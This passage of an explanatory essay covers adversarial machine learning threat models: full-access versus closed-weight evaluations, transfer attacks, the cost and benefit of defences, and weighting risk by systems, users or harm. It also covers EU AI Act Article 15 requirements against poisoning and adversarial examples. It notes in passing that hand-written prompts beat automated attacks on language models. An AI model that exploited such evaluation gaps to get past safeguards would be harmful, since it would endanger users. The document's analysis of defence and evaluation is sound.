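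accuracy under the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under the full-access attack tested ≤ accuracy under a less informed attack

The first inequality always holds, but the second holds only if the researchers' attack is strong, and for language models it often isn't. *Adversarial Alignment* reports that people who write prompts by hand still outperform automated attacks, including those that use the weights. A language model could therefore pass a full-access test and still fail against someone with only a chat window. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the test was incomplete.

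A tester can give the attacker every weight and still forbid changes to the input that a real attacker would make, as the rule for the handwritten digits did. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the Gilmer and Carlini papers, helped introduce the small-change rule as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions did not seem to carry over. Carlini and colleagues agree that the rule is a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic rules too. Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it.

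Evidence about access helps with a different part of the test, deciding what the attacker wants and can do. Carlini and colleagues write that defending one spam filter from outsiders calls for a very different evaluation from studying how badly a self-driving car's vision could fail. The spam filter's owner can use evidence about access to decide that spammers control the whole email but never see the weights. Kerckhoffs's principle still applies, so the owner shouldn't count on spammers not knowing how the defence works.

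Closed weights may also protect a model less than its owner expects. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested nine attacks that craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against another, covering 181 models in all. It concludes that researchers had severely underestimated these attacks, especially against defended models. This supports Grosse and colleagues' call for more work on attackers who know neither the model nor its data, but it also means that researchers should not stop studying evasion just because few deployed models have open weights.

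### Choosing what to fund or fix first

A company that spends a month protecting a model against white-box evasion can't spend the same month checking its training data. Defences can also make a model less accurate for ordinary users. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended image classifier was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. If p is the share of inputs that come from attackers, the break-even point is where:

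p × accuracy gained under attack = (1 − p) × accuracy lost without an attack

To break even at 7.1%, a defence must gain about 13 times as much under attack as it loses without one. If a stronger attack halved that gain, the break-even point would rise to about 13%. A company therefore needs to know both how often attackers appear and how well the defence works against a strong attack.

The survey's 4.1% for white-box evasion can't substitute for p, because it is a share of systems and p is a share of the inputs to one system. A company with closed weights could receive more malicious inputs than one with public weights.

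Researchers who study language models face a similar choice. They can get full access to models with public weights, but many of the most widely used models are commercial products that add filters and watch for suspicious accounts. *Adversarial Alignment* recommends working mainly on public models because other researchers can repeat the results. It acknowledges the objection that this could widen the gap between research and real attacks, which have to get past the whole product. A team whose budget is too small for both is better off with public models if it wants to learn why a defence works, and with the commercial product if it wants to know whether that product's users are safe today.

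### Weighting by system, user or harm

Whether access is rare also depends on what is counted. Suppose there are 100 systems. Ninety-nine are closed and have 1,000 users each, and one is open and has 10 million users. The open system is 1% of all systems, but its share of users is:

10,000,000 ÷ (10,000,000 + 99 × 1,000) ≈ 99%

Accounting for harm can reverse the result again. Suppose the open system is a photo app that is certain to be attacked this year, and the attack would cost $1 per user. Suppose the closed systems help doctors choose treatments, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being attacked this year, at a cost of $10,000 per user.

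| What is counted | Open system | 99 closed systems | Open system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Users | 10 million | 99,000 | 99% |
| Harm if attackers succeed everywhere | $10 million | $990 million | 1% |
| Expected harm this year | $10 million | $0.99 million | 91% |

A regulator planning inspections should count systems, because inspectors have to visit each one. A researcher who wants to know how many developers could use a new defence should also count systems. A consumer organisation that wants to know how many people depend on exposed systems should count users.

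Expected harm, together with the cost of each repair, is the best basis for deciding what to fund or fix first. In this example, the open system should come first. But if the chance of an attack on each closed system rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the closed systems' expected harm would be $19.8 million, more than the open system's. The third row is useful for emergency planning because it shows how much damage would be possible if all the closed systems leaked at once.

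Grosse and colleagues did not collect each respondent's number of users or possible losses. The few respondents with public weights could serve most of the users in the sample or almost none. The survey can therefore help researchers find neglected settings, but a funder can't use it alone to rank risks.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

This dispute has practical consequences for companies because the EU AI Act requires protection that is "appropriate" to the risk. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve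 and control attacks, including poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

These requirements do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. The wording of Article 15 did not change. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can limit the requirements for some Annex I products if other EU laws protect people at least as well.

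The article does not specify the appropriate level of protection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that this depends on the system's purpose, the state of the art, and circumstances that the provider knows about or can foresee, and that acceptable risks may remain. The paper also notes that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attacks, which suggests a slightly lower standard for attacks. A provider therefore probably doesn't have to show that its model withstands every white-box attack, though a full-access test could still be good evidence of resilience.

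The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Evidence about access bears mainly on the probability. Grosse and colleagues call the words "where appropriate" crucial, because not every attack is possible against every system. But the relevant access is to the provider's own system, and a survey average is weak evidence of that. Suppose a lender retrains its credit model on customers' repayment records. Customers can influence those records, so the lender can't dismiss poisoning just because only 6.6% of survey respondents had public training data. A lender that trained its model once, on old records it has checked, has a better case for spending less on defenses against poisoning.

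Nolte and colleagues also argue that providers should assess each component separately, including the training data, the pre-trained parts, the model and its inputs. A provider could start by recording who can read, change or query each one. Article 15 requires consistent cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle, so the provider should update this record when access changes, including through foreseeable changes such as a planned phone app.

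Rare access can still justify protection if the possible harm is severe. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that a provider's obligations should reflect both the severity and the uncertainty of a risk. The 2023 survey does not show how many outsiders could reach weights that respondents kept under access control, so a provider could hardly use it to prove that such access is negligible.

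The phrase "unauthorised third parties" raises the same problem of definition as the surveys. A loan applicant has permission to submit an application, but presumably not one crafted to exploit a flaw in the model. If permission to use a system were enough to make someone authorised, Article 15 would not cover many of the people best placed to submit adversarial examples, an attack it names. More plausibly, a customer who exploits a vulnerability is acting without authorisation. A provider that followed Grosse and colleagues' definition, which does not count clients as third parties, could then overlook attackers whom the law covers.
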